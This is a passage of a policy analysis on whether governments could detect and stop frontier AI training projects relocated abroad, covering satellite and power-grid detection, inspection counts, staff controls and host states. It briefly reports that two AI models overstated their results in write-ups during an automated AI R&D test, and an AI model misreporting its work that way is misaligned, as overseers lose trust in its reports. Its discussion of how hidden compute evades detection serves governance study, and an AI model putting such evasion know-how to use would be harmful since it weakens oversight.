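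The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin because it comes from one small test. Joshua Clymer's classifier for recognising data centres identified every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

The test may also overstate how useful satellites are, since recognising a data centre in a given picture is easier than finding one somewhere in a country. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for tracking construction at known sites than for finding unknown ones, and doubts that analysts could always spot even a very large data centre without knowing where to look. Scher and Thiergart write that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind.

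A frontier project on one site would be well above the threshold; the largest training run on Poleg's chart drew about ten times as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners make a serious effort, but they think it would be difficult to hide 100,000, which is about what xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that splitting a run over many small sites can weaken this kind of oversight.

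### What a country can learn from its own grid

A government with access to electricity records could find much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses data on American buildings and power lines to calculate how small. He asks whether utilities could spot an unregistered site with 16 H100-equivalents, the most that a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let owners keep without registering them.

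An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt (kW), so 16 of them draw about 16 kW. Parshall adds 60 percent for cooling, which gives 26 kW, or about as much as 20 American households use. That load would be obvious on a household meter but less obvious among businesses, since about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW.

What gives the site away is how steadily it uses power. Engineers measure this with the load factor:

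load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A training site runs around the clock, so its load factor (average power use divided by peak use) is close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a typical business that closes at night. Parshall looked at 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, and only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Inspectors could visit the few buildings with load factors that high. The sample was mostly universities and public buildings, so the share among businesses may be different.

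Utilities can also look at the feeders, the roughly 200,000 lines that carry power from local substations to customers. A 16-chip site adds about 1 percent to the load on one of a feeder's three wires at peak times. In Parshall's tests on a substation meter measuring a load of about 1 MW, the jump in load when such a site switched on was smaller than ordinary changes during the day, but seven or eight times the background noise at night.

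Parshall had less success with a more ambitious method, which looks for the small rise and fall in power that repeats with every training step. He could detect this pattern at every meter he tested, but the method raised too many false alarms. Even one false alarm a day on each feeder would give utilities across the country about six million a month to handle.

### Why a fast training run is easier to see

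Parshall also works out the power needed for a run of 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the EU AI Act's threshold. The number of chips depends on how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds available)

An H100 can do at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision he assumes, and he expects a developer to get 40 percent of that. Finishing the run in 740 days would take about 19,800 chips. With cooling, they would draw an average of 32 MW, three times the threshold for satellites.

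Parshall allows two years because a developer gains nothing from a run so long that a rival could start later, with better chips and methods, and finish first. But that figure assumes that a treaty has already slowed AI progress. At today's pace, he puts the longest run worth starting at about four and a half months. By the same arithmetic, finishing 10²⁷ operations in that time would take about 107,000 chips and 170 MW. A relocated developer racing its competitors would therefore be much easier to see than one that could take two years.

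### How many inspections it would take

Grid data cannot settle every case. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American premises already use so much electricity that an extra 26 kW would not stand out. The government would have to send inspectors to check them, and he calculates how many visits it would take to find at least one site belonging to a secret project:

visits = *N* × [1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*S*)]

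Here *N* is the number of premises, *S* is the number of sites in the project, and *g* is the chance of success the government wants. For a run of 10²⁶ operations on 16-chip sites, Parshall puts *S* at 131. Finding at least one site with 95 percent probability takes about 5,300 random visits, or roughly 2,650 a year over two years. For comparison, the federal workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

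Smaller runs are harder to catch because inspectors have fewer sites to find. To catch a run of 10²⁵ operations, they would need about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 if they did not know how big the sites were. All these figures assume that inspectors who visit the right building always find the computers. If they missed them half the time, the government would generally need at least twice as many visits.

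So the inspection workload looks manageable for a run of 10²⁶ operations or more, provided the government passes a law allowing the inspections and pays for them. Finding one site would prove only that the project existed. Inspectors would still have to trace the other sites, perhaps from contracts or network records, before they could end it.

### The cannabis growers of British Columbia

Utilities have already searched for thousands of hidden loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro, the province's public utility. That is an average of 97 MW, close to the power of the largest training run on Poleg's chart. Parshall estimates from police records of seized equipment that the growers had 3,000 to 4,800 sites, each with 20 to 32 kW of lighting. BC Hydro had been catching perhaps a tenth of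 them each year.

The utility then installed smart meters, which record each customer's use at least every hour. It also set up about 9,000 measurement points on its network to compare the power entering each feeder with the power its customers' meters recorded. A gap suggested theft, so field staff investigated. BC Hydro says theft fell by more than 80 percent, although an opposition politician disputed its figures at the time.

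Theft had been falling since 2012, at first mostly because of smart meters. Feeder readings were not compared with meter readings until about 2015, so the case is weaker evidence for monitoring the grid itself than the 80 percent figure suggests.

The BC Hydro case also involved theft, and the method finds only power that nobody pays for. A developer that can afford thousands of AI chips could pay its electricity bill. BC Hydro had a financial reason to find the thieves, but a utility has no such reason to investigate a customer who pays in full. Parshall concedes that a paying site would be found only if a regulator asked the utility to look for it.

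Some possible host states have similar tools. Between 2020 and 2025, Malaysia's national utility, TNB, found 14,489 premises where crypto miners were stealing power. It watches for sudden rises in demand and has tried out meters on local transformers.

### Which methods need the host's help

A home state can photograph a foreign site from orbit without the host state's permission. Aircraft can take closer pictures, but the host can bar them from its airspace. The host's utilities hold the grid data, and only the host can let inspectors into a building or order the utilities to search their records.

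Parshall's results therefore apply to a relocated project only if the host government cooperates. Without its help, the home state would have to rely mainly on satellites, supplemented by informants and other intelligence. The smallest site it could expect to find would be about 10 MW, almost 400 times the size of the smallest that Parshall thinks a country could find on its own grid. A host could protect a project without lying about it, by not asking its utilities any questions.

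### Who is using the computers

Power and cooling also reveal very little about who is using a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's IT power at 237 MW and its computing capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents. Google owns the chips, and the entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but labels this "speculative". Analysts are unsure who uses this well-documented site in Nebraska, and they would probably know less about one whose owners were trying to hide.

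Ownership records do not solve this, because most frontier developers rent at least some of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most of them do not own the chips they use for training. Rental agreements are often secret. Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1 in Memphis through a contract, which satellite images could not have shown.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, whom Parshall cites, found that the pattern of a data centre's power use can show whether it is training a model or running a finished one for users. An inspector with access to the site's meter might learn that someone was training a model there, but to identify them, a government would still need the landlord's contracts, payment records or an employee willing to talk.

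### Seeing a site and stopping it

Authorities that found a site have closed it mostly where they could also cut off its power or withdraw a permit. In two crypto-mining cases, they could act without a foreign government's help. State Grid, the Chinese state electricity company, identified 26 suspected mining projects in Sichuan province in June 2021, and on 18 June officials ordered local governments to shut them within two days. In Chelan County, Washington, the public utility had found 28 unauthorised mining operations by March 2018 and shut down 19 of them.

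xAI's Colossus site in Memphis is a less clear-cut example. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but by April 2025 pictures from a specially hired aircraft showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and in October a satellite image showed 12. The pictures gave residents evidence, but they could use it because the turbines needed a permit from local regulators. Nobody in Memphis could have done much with the same photographs of a site in Malaysia.

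A home state cannot cut the power to a data centre abroad or withdraw its permit. It could show the pictures to the host government or to the companies that supply the chips, but it would depend on them to act. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not say what a government should do next.

A government's options would depend partly on how early it found the site. Satellites can track a new site from the time the land is cleared, before most of the chips arrive, which might give the home state time to stop deliveries or put pressure on the host. A developer that rented an existing data centre would give no such warning, because the building would already be there with its cooling fans running. A three-month training run could be over before anyone learned that the customer had changed.

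## Whether specialist staff would follow and can be held to account

The people working on a secret training run know whose model it is, which satellite images cannot show. A state can also pressure them more easily than a data centre abroad, because most of them have a passport to renew, relatives at home and money in a bank. How much this helps the state depends on how many people the project needs and whether it could replace those who refused to move.

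### How many people a frontier developer needs

BetonSports mostly needed people to answer telephones. Binance needed programmers, lawyers and security specialists, but banks and software companies all over the world employ people with those skills.

The leading AI developers now have more than twice as many staff as the 1,700 BetonSports had in Costa Rica. OpenAI planned to almost double its workforce during 2026 (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reports a planned rise from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000, or about 12 new people a day. The only source for Anthropic is a weak one, Mentat's anonymous briefing *The first frontier lab files*, which puts its staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. Both companies publish headcounts only occasionally, so Epoch AI has to estimate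 their current size.

A relocated project could manage with far fewer people. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs had grown to 31 percent of open positions at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI. Owners who wanted a model for their own use would need no sales staff and almost no one to build apps or support customers.

Developers don't publish how many of their staff have hard-to-replace experience of large training runs, but older headcounts give an upper limit for that time. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, and Anthropic had started that year with 85, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. So a few hundred people at most, including non-technical staff, produced the best model of its time. Training has become more complicated since then, and the essential group at each company may well be several times larger, but it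 is probably still in the hundreds.

Much of what these people know is unpublished and comes from training runs that went wrong. Faulty chips interrupted Meta's Llama 3 run about four times a day. When a model's error suddenly rises, engineers have to work out whether the cause is a broken chip, bad data or a flaw in the method, while a 100 MW cluster costs its owner more than $2 million a day. Few engineers have practised this, because few organisations have ever owned a cluster that big. A frontier team might therefore be much harder to assemble in a new country than the BetonSports telephone staff, even if it were smaller.

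### The 2022 rule on Americans in Chinese chipmaking

The United States has already tried to pull its own citizens out of a foreign industry. In October 2022 it barred "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents living abroad, from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese factories without a licence. Until then its export controls on China had applied to companies and other organisations but not to individuals, according to *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022). The rule potentially affected hundreds of executives and professionals with US citizenship, including some founders.

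Companies reacted within days. Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, told its American employees to stop research immediately. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, told its US staff to halt all contact with Chinese customers. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory maker, asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, and several had already gone, according to Euronews' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022). YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who holds a US passport, had stepped down shortly before the rule came out, and TechSpot's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* suggests that he expected it. Semiconductor Digest carried reports of resignations at ChangXin Memory and two other Chinese organisations.

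Fear of prosecution seems to have driven many of these people to resign when they may not have had to. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022) called it inaccurate to say that the rule had forced out every American in Chinese chipmaking. The rule applied only to chips beyond certain technical thresholds, and people were partly reacting to how they thought the government would enforce it. The text in force in August 2026, published in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, is narrower than the reaction in 2022 suggests. For chips, it covers people who authorise shipments of certain items, deliver them or service them. It exempts clerical work. It also exempts Americans employed by companies based in the US or in listed friendly countries, unless a Chinese parent owns most of the company.

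The threat did not work on everyone. Gerald Yin founded AMEC, one of China's largest suppliers of chipmaking equipment. In 2022, he and six of its top managers and researchers were American citizens, according to Mezha.Media. Caixin Global (2026) noted that AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed Yin as a US citizen, but its 2024 report listed him as Chinese. He kept his company and gave up his American nationality. A founder committed enough to move an AI project abroad might also change nationality, but the engineers he needs might go home.

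The 2022 rule would not stop an American from training a model in Malaysia today. But the same regulation has a much broader ban on helping with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and some foreign military intelligence. It covers any "contract, service, or employment" that an American knows may assist such work. The Commerce Department can also tell a particular person that an activity needs a licence because it might provide this kind of support. It can give this notice orally if it follows up with a letter within two working days. The department justified the chip restrictions by saying that the restricted activities could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and it could try the same argument with a frontier model. If the developer had moved to an allied country, the department would have to make sure that no exclusion for friendly companies applied.

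### Controls on sharing know-how

A rule based on US citizenship does not cover a Canadian or Indian researcher who leaves San Francisco. US export law does cover foreign staff while they are in the country, because it treats showing them controlled technology as an export to their home country, known as a "deemed export".

The June 2026 order against Anthropic barred the company's foreign staff from using the restricted models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. A developer that remained under such an order for long would have to reorganize its teams by nationality.

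Knowledge that people already have is much harder to control. The 2022 rule excludes published information and the results of fundamental research, which cover a large part of machine learning. An unpublished training recipe could be controlled technology or a trade secret, but a prosecutor would have to show that somebody passed it on. Former employers can delay moves with contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI companies, factors in bans of 6 to 12 months when it estimates how fast new labs can hire. That is a long time in this industry, but Californian courts generally refuse to enforce these clauses against employees, and many of the relevant people work there.

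### Arresting an executive between flights

Countries usually get hold of suspects abroad through extradition, in which one country formally asks another to hand the person over. Treaties normally require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens.

US authorities arrested David Carruthers, the British chief executive of BetonSports, in July 2006 during a layover in Dallas on his way from London to Costa Rica, so prosecutors needed no foreign court. Extradition would have been awkward because he worked in Costa Rica, his company's shares traded openly in London, and Britain allowed online betting. Carruthers spent most of the next three years under supervision near St Louis, pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy in 2009 and received a 33-month sentence in January 2010. For a state that wanted quick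 results, the arrest mattered more than the conviction, because the company stopped serving Americans within weeks, while the case took three and a half years.

Arresting an executive does not always lead to a trial. In September 2006 police in New York detained Peter Dicks, the chairman of another British betting company, Sportingbet, on a warrant from Louisiana. New York's governor declined to send him there, and he went home. In December 2018 Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. She fought extradition for almost three years, then made a deal with American prosecutors and returned to China.

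Arrest would be a serious threat to the head of an AI company, who has to meet investors, chip suppliers and politicians in many countries. But an executive who moved a company abroad before the home state passed its training rule may have committed no crime. If the host state had no such rule, dual criminality, the requirement that an act be a crime in both countries, would rule out extradition. The home state's government must also want to punish him. Changpeng Zhao served four months in prison over Binance, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

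Ordinary researchers run a smaller risk of arrest. Prosecutors indicted only eleven people in the original BetonSports case. An engineer would probably worry more about being unable to visit home for years, particularly if a comparable job is available without that restriction.

### China's travel limits and the Manus case

China tries to stop its specialists from leaving. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. China already had such limits for nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies. New travel rules that took effect on 15 September ban people from leaving if the authorities consider them a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs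 to protect 'national security'* (2026). Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, says the authorities can now keep engineers, founders and specialists in the country.

Two weeks later the limits were extended to families. Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for a short holiday, 吳 reports, again citing Bloomberg. It is unclear whether this rule covers the relatives of everyone on the list, which officials expect to grow. One likely purpose is to prevent whole families from emigrating, since an executive whose children are still in Beijing has a strong reason to come back.

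These limits may backfire by encouraging younger people to leave. According to InternetUA's summary of the Bloomberg report, ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Graduate students who expect to become important enough to need permission to leave have a reason to go before that happens.

Chinese officials had become more worried about losing talent after the sale of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it laid off staff in China and presented Manus as a Singapore company, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for about $2 billion.

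China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus on national security grounds in spring 2026, although Meta is American and Manus had moved to Singapore. Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product, and that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data generated since the purchase. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was operating independently again under its founding team by early September.

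Manus had moved its legal home to Singapore and many of its jobs out of China, but China could still undo its completed sale to Meta, so a Singapore address may not protect other founders either. But China took about four months to block the purchase, and Meta and Manus took several more to separate, so a three-month training run could have begun and ended in that time. China also reversed a change of ownership, which is easier than stopping technical work. As far as the reports show, it did not make Manus return to China or stop the founders from running the company.

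### Teams that can leave without their machines

A democratic state would struggle to copy the Chinese system. American courts recognise a right to travel abroad, though in *Haig v. Agee* (1981) the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing its agents. The government might persuade a court that a few people carrying the secrets of a dangerous model posed a similar threat, but it could hardly revoke the passports of everyone in an industry.

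So a team can leave even if its machines cannot be moved. Woodruff expects people to notice a mass departure, but a project that needs a hundred specialists could recruit them from several companies over a year, and their resignations would look like normal turnover. According to FutureSearch, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left senior positions at Google to found a small lab called Discovery Loop. Another new lab, Reflection AI, has grown to about 320 people, although few of them can be identified as senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

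Pressure on specialists can also encourage them to leave. More than 1,400 Chinese academics gave up their American affiliations in 2021, 22 percent more than the year before, and Gordon links this to a more hostile working environment. The US had been investigating scientists with ties to China. It charged one of them, the MIT professor Gang Chen, and dropped the case a year later. If a home state suspected every foreign researcher of planning to leave, it might push some of them to join the project it wanted to prevent.

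Specialists don't have to live in the host state. They can run a cluster in Johor from Toronto or Zurich over the internet, as most engineers already do with distant data centres. But they remain subject to the law of the country where they live, which gives the home state more governments to ask for help.

On balance, controlling staff is less effective than controlling chips at keeping a determined founder from leaving, but more effective at depriving him of a full team. The 2022 rule worked mainly on people who had other jobs to go to, and frontier researchers have plenty.

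### Whether AI could replace the missing staff

All of this assumes that a project needs hundreds of people, which AI may be changing. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising it. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, with a team behind him, did most of the work and spent about $120,000 on AI, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

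In a rewrite, though, engineers can test the new program against the old one, which already defines what it should do. A new frontier model has no such reference. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how much time each change took, so one person could be overseeing the work of ten. But in an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

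Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested the scarcer skill directly. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of inventiveness.

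Together, these results suggest that AI can already replace many programmers but not yet the people who work out how to train a better model. A relocated developer would therefore still need researchers with new ideas to stay at the frontier. If it only wanted to repeat last year's best training run, it could use known methods and might manage with a few dozen experienced people and a large number of AI agents.

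The leading companies are trying to close the remaining gap. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October 2026 share-sale filing and describes AI that improves AI as its core business plan, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. If that plan succeeds, a developer that left with its model weights would need far fewer of its staff to follow, because the model could do much of their work. A developer without a strong model would have to rent one, and the June order showed how quickly Washington can have a rented American model switched off. It could use a published Chinese model instead, though this would probably be a few months behind.

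Automation would also leave fewer people for a state to question or arrest. A project with 20 staff has fewer possible informants than one with 500, and the founders could choose all 20 for their loyalty.

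## Which countries would host a relocated project and whether they would protect it

A home state that wants to act against a project abroad usually needs the host state's help. American prosecutors could pursue the BetonSports case without Costa Rica's help because the bettors, telephone lines and banks were in the United States. A training project can operate without such ties to its home state, so whether that state can stop it may depend on the host.

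### What a host has to provide

Tiny countries can host betting sites or shell companies, since a licence costs very little to issue. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 100,000 people where Kaplan once set up an entity, became a centre of online gambling and tried to protect the industry. In 2003 it complained to the World Trade Organization that US gambling laws broke American trade commitments, and it won. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. The United States still kept its laws, and Antigua was too small to force it to change them.

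Even a frontier project of 100 or 200 MW would need far more from its host than a haven for shell companies usually provides. The New Carlisle site has cost $39.3 billion, more than fifteen times Antigua's annual economic output. Costa Rica generates about 1,400 MW on average, and a site like New Carlisle, running at a normal load, would raise the country's electricity demand by more than half. Someone also has to supply the capital, obtain the chips and guard the building.

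A developer in a hurry would also care how soon a data centre could start running. The Carnegie Endowment modelled a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries and estimated that going from approval to first operation would take about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each year of delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. The estimates are rough and leave out the earliest planning stages, but the 20-month gap between the UAE and Germany is large enough to matter.

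Possible hosts fall roughly into three groups: allies of the home state that have their own strong regulators, states that rely on the United States for chips and military protection, and rival powers that can resist American pressure.

### Allies with their own regulators

Finland welcomes data centres but still regulates them. In September 2026 Google announced a €13 billion investment in AI infrastructure there, its largest in Europe, and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo praised the decision. About six weeks later Finland's licensing authority told a Google subsidiary to suspend most site preparation at Muhos and Kajaani until it had finished the environmental assessments, according to *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026). By then crews had cleared an estimated 250,000 trees at Muhos. More than 96,000 Finns have signed a petition for tighter control of data centres,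 including a fee to compensate local communities.

The authority was concerned about trees, topsoil and drainage, and nothing suggests it would ask what model a company planned to train. But within weeks of the government's welcome, it could tell a company as powerful as Google to stop work. A safety regulator with similar powers could stop a training run.

A home state should find it fairly easy to locate a project in an allied country and learn who owns it, because permits and court records are often public. Getting the ally to act is less certain if the two countries have different rules. The United States, for example, prosecuted David Carruthers over online betting that Britain allowed. Allies will sometimes help even when the consequences for them are serious. After Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at Washington's request, China detained two Canadians and held them until the day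 she went home.

An ally could also take the developer's side and still fail to protect it. In 2018 the EU forbade European companies to obey renewed American sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it relied on American banks and shareholders. A European government that sheltered a developer would have the same trouble getting chip suppliers and cloud companies to defy Washington. It would also have little computing power to offer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe seem to have less computing power combined than the New Carlisle data centre.

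### States that depend on American chips and protection

The Gulf states can build quickly because their governments can order state-owned utilities to put AI first. They also have enough electricity for such a project. Together they generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, and New Carlisle running at full power all year would use about 11 terawatt-hours, or 1.4 percent of that. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that the region could host as many data centres as the world will need, but a relocated developer would need only one or two.

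The chips would come from the United States. On a visit in May 2025, President Trump agreed to supply them to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and the agreements included plans for enormous data centres. The Cipher Brief calls one of them the largest AI campus outside the United States, and reports fears that China might gain access to the technology through the Gulf. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised continuing to build with both countries, under security conditions that would stop them from overtaking the United States in computing power.

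There is some evidence that a host in this position gives way when the US government insists. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had close links with Chinese suppliers. Under American pressure, it said in late 2023 that it would phase out their hardware, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. A Gulf government that protected a developer fleeing regulation would risk its own access to American chips, which China could not soon replace.

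The US government can also give orders to American companies that run data centres abroad, because international law lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Lawfare is more pessimistic because US regulators have no jurisdiction over data centres there and fewer tools to use, but this applies to the buildings rather than to any American companies operating them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of them, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent.

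Those shares are only a first estimate. The data stop in 2024, before the big Gulf deals, and Richardson and colleagues found no named operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total. They also used money as a stand-in for computing power, because few owners publish their chip counts. Even where a government has a legal claim over an operator, that does not guarantee control. The host could order Amazon to keep a site running while Washington ordered it shut down. An American company with most of its business at home would presumably obey Washington, unless the host had put its own people in charge of the machines.

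Other home states would need the United States to use this leverage for them. If a developer left Canada for Abu Dhabi, the US government might value its arrangements with the UAE more than a Canadian safety law.

Host countries and American companies also depend on each other. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that several frontier developers rely on private capital and that Gulf investors have used state wealth to take stakes in AI infrastructure. If a tenth of American AI computing were in the Gulf, cutting off the host would hurt American companies too. The Carnegie Endowment thinks a state or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply could do real damage by threatening to take it offline.

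Abu Dhabi has also invested in a business with a criminal record. MGX, an investment company backed by its government, put $2 billion into Binance in March 2025, sixteen months after the exchange pleaded guilty in the United States. But Binance had by then agreed to pay its penalties and accept a monitor, so the UAE was not defying anyone. It is less clear whether the UAE would shelter a company that the United States was still pursuing, and no case involving an AI developer has tested this.

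### Rival powers

China could refuse American demands and has plenty of electricity. In 2024 it generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Its shortage of chips is the main obstacle. In 2025 it had only about 14 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters.

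A home state might still detect a project in China by satellite and learn from intelligence sources who was behind it. It could also stop new American chips from arriving. It could do almost nothing else quickly, because no Chinese utility or court would act on its request.

Rival governments sometimes expect the people they protect to be useful. Jan Marsalek, a senior executive of the German payments company Wirecard, fled when it collapsed in 2020. German prosecutors want him for fraud, and journalists have traced him to Moscow. British prosecutors later told a court that he had directed a spy ring for Russia. The founder of an AI project could offer much more than Marsalek, so a rival government would have more reason to demand something in return for protection.

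A project that moved to a rival power such as China would not necessarily escape regulation, since China also has rules on AI. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, but not models that a developer builds and keeps to itself. A project that pleased the authorities could therefore train in private with little public regulation, though after seeing Manus leave for Singapore, officials would probably watch it closely. Few American researchers would want to join such a project, and those who did would find it hard to go home.

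### What has moved so far

No frontier developer has yet moved abroad to escape a safety rule. But American companies have been putting data centres in other countries, and some of their reasons are similar.

In August 2026 Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power for AI, arranged to use 250 MW of capacity at data centres in Saudi Arabia. Its partner is Humain, an AI company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman founded in 2025. Vipul Prakash, Together AI's chief executive, said that many American communities did not want data centres and that cancellations and moratoriums were making capacity scarcer (Wright, 2026, *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*). Amazon, SpaceXAI and Microsoft also have partnerships with Humain.

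Together AI is adding computers abroad but staying based in the United States, so it remains under American law. The 250 MW is more than twice the power of the largest training run on Poleg's chart, but Together AI is not a frontier developer and may never use that much power on a single model.

The moratoriums Prakash complained about are real. In July 2026 New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that cloud companies build. The New Republic reported that Texas announced a pause on 3 August, to last until regulators had audited the state's data centres. If these limits drove Together AI to Saudi Arabia, the move was a mild form of regulatory flight, from rules about land and electricity. It would also fit Carnegie's finding that companies choosing a site care most about speed.

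American companies are also expanding in Latin America. In 2024 Google announced a data centre in Uruguay worth about $850 million, and in September 2025 CloudHQ announced a $4.8 billion campus in the Mexican region of Querétaro. Mexico's installed data centre capacity grew by 142 percent between 2024 and 2026. The New Republic describes the expansion as at least a partial escape from public anger in the United States, helped by cheap land, renewable power and governments that favour deregulation.

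The dates only partly support that reading. Both announcements came well before the New York and Texas moratoriums, and cloud companies have long built abroad to be near their customers. These sites are also small by frontier standards. At Epoch AI's typical price for an AI data centre, $850 million would buy about 19 MW. Like Together AI, the companies are staying in the United States and only adding sites abroad.

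Latin American governments have little bargaining power while companies are still choosing a site. Mexico does not require data centres to report their electricity or water use, and Brazil's plan to tie tax breaks to clean energy was still under debate in August, almost a year after its introduction. The New Republic warns that companies could easily play one country off against another. A developer looking for a government with few requirements might find one in the region, but the region depends on American companies for its AI and would struggle to protect the developer from Washington.

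Austria's proposal in June 2026 is the only one of these cases that might move a frontier developer itself. Stanciuc reports that Alexander Pröll, in a letter to the European Commission, offered Anthropic legal certainty, market access, capital and values that would suit it. Pröll's wording could mean relocating the whole company to Europe, including its headquarters, staff and future training. It could also mean opening a large European subsidiary, in which case Anthropic would remain an American company.

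Anthropic had not asked to leave. Pröll was responding to an American order on who could use Anthropic's models, and a move to the EU would have put the company under the AI Act. The Recursive found it ironic that a law that critics had blamed for keeping developers out of Europe was now a reason to invite one. *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026) rated the plan's chances as slim.

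### The American threat to tax data centres abroad

President Trump objected to Google's plans in Finland before they ran into trouble with Finland itself. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that he was "not happy" with them and wanted the company to reconsider, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). He said Google had made the plans because it found American permits too difficult to get.

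On 20 November Trump told reporters that the United States would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, then said that they could but would pay "a tremendous tax". He also said that his administration would not let a proposed site in Finland go ahead, according to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He said he worried that China would otherwise take all the data centres. Trump also wants the most advanced AI to remain in American hands, according to Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*.

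Trump gave no rate, date or list of companies. He said he had not yet told his own officials, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). Apparently, no order or bill had followed by early December.

Congress would have to approve a new tax. Many of the Democrats who won seats in November had promised to restrict data centres at home, and they may not want to punish companies for building them abroad. The president could act sooner by refusing export licences for the chips.

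Even a large tax might not stop a determined company. The Carnegie Endowment's figures imply that if building abroad got a 100 MW site running a year sooner, the company would still come out ahead after paying any tax below about $550 million. A company trying to escape a safety rule altogether might pay far more.

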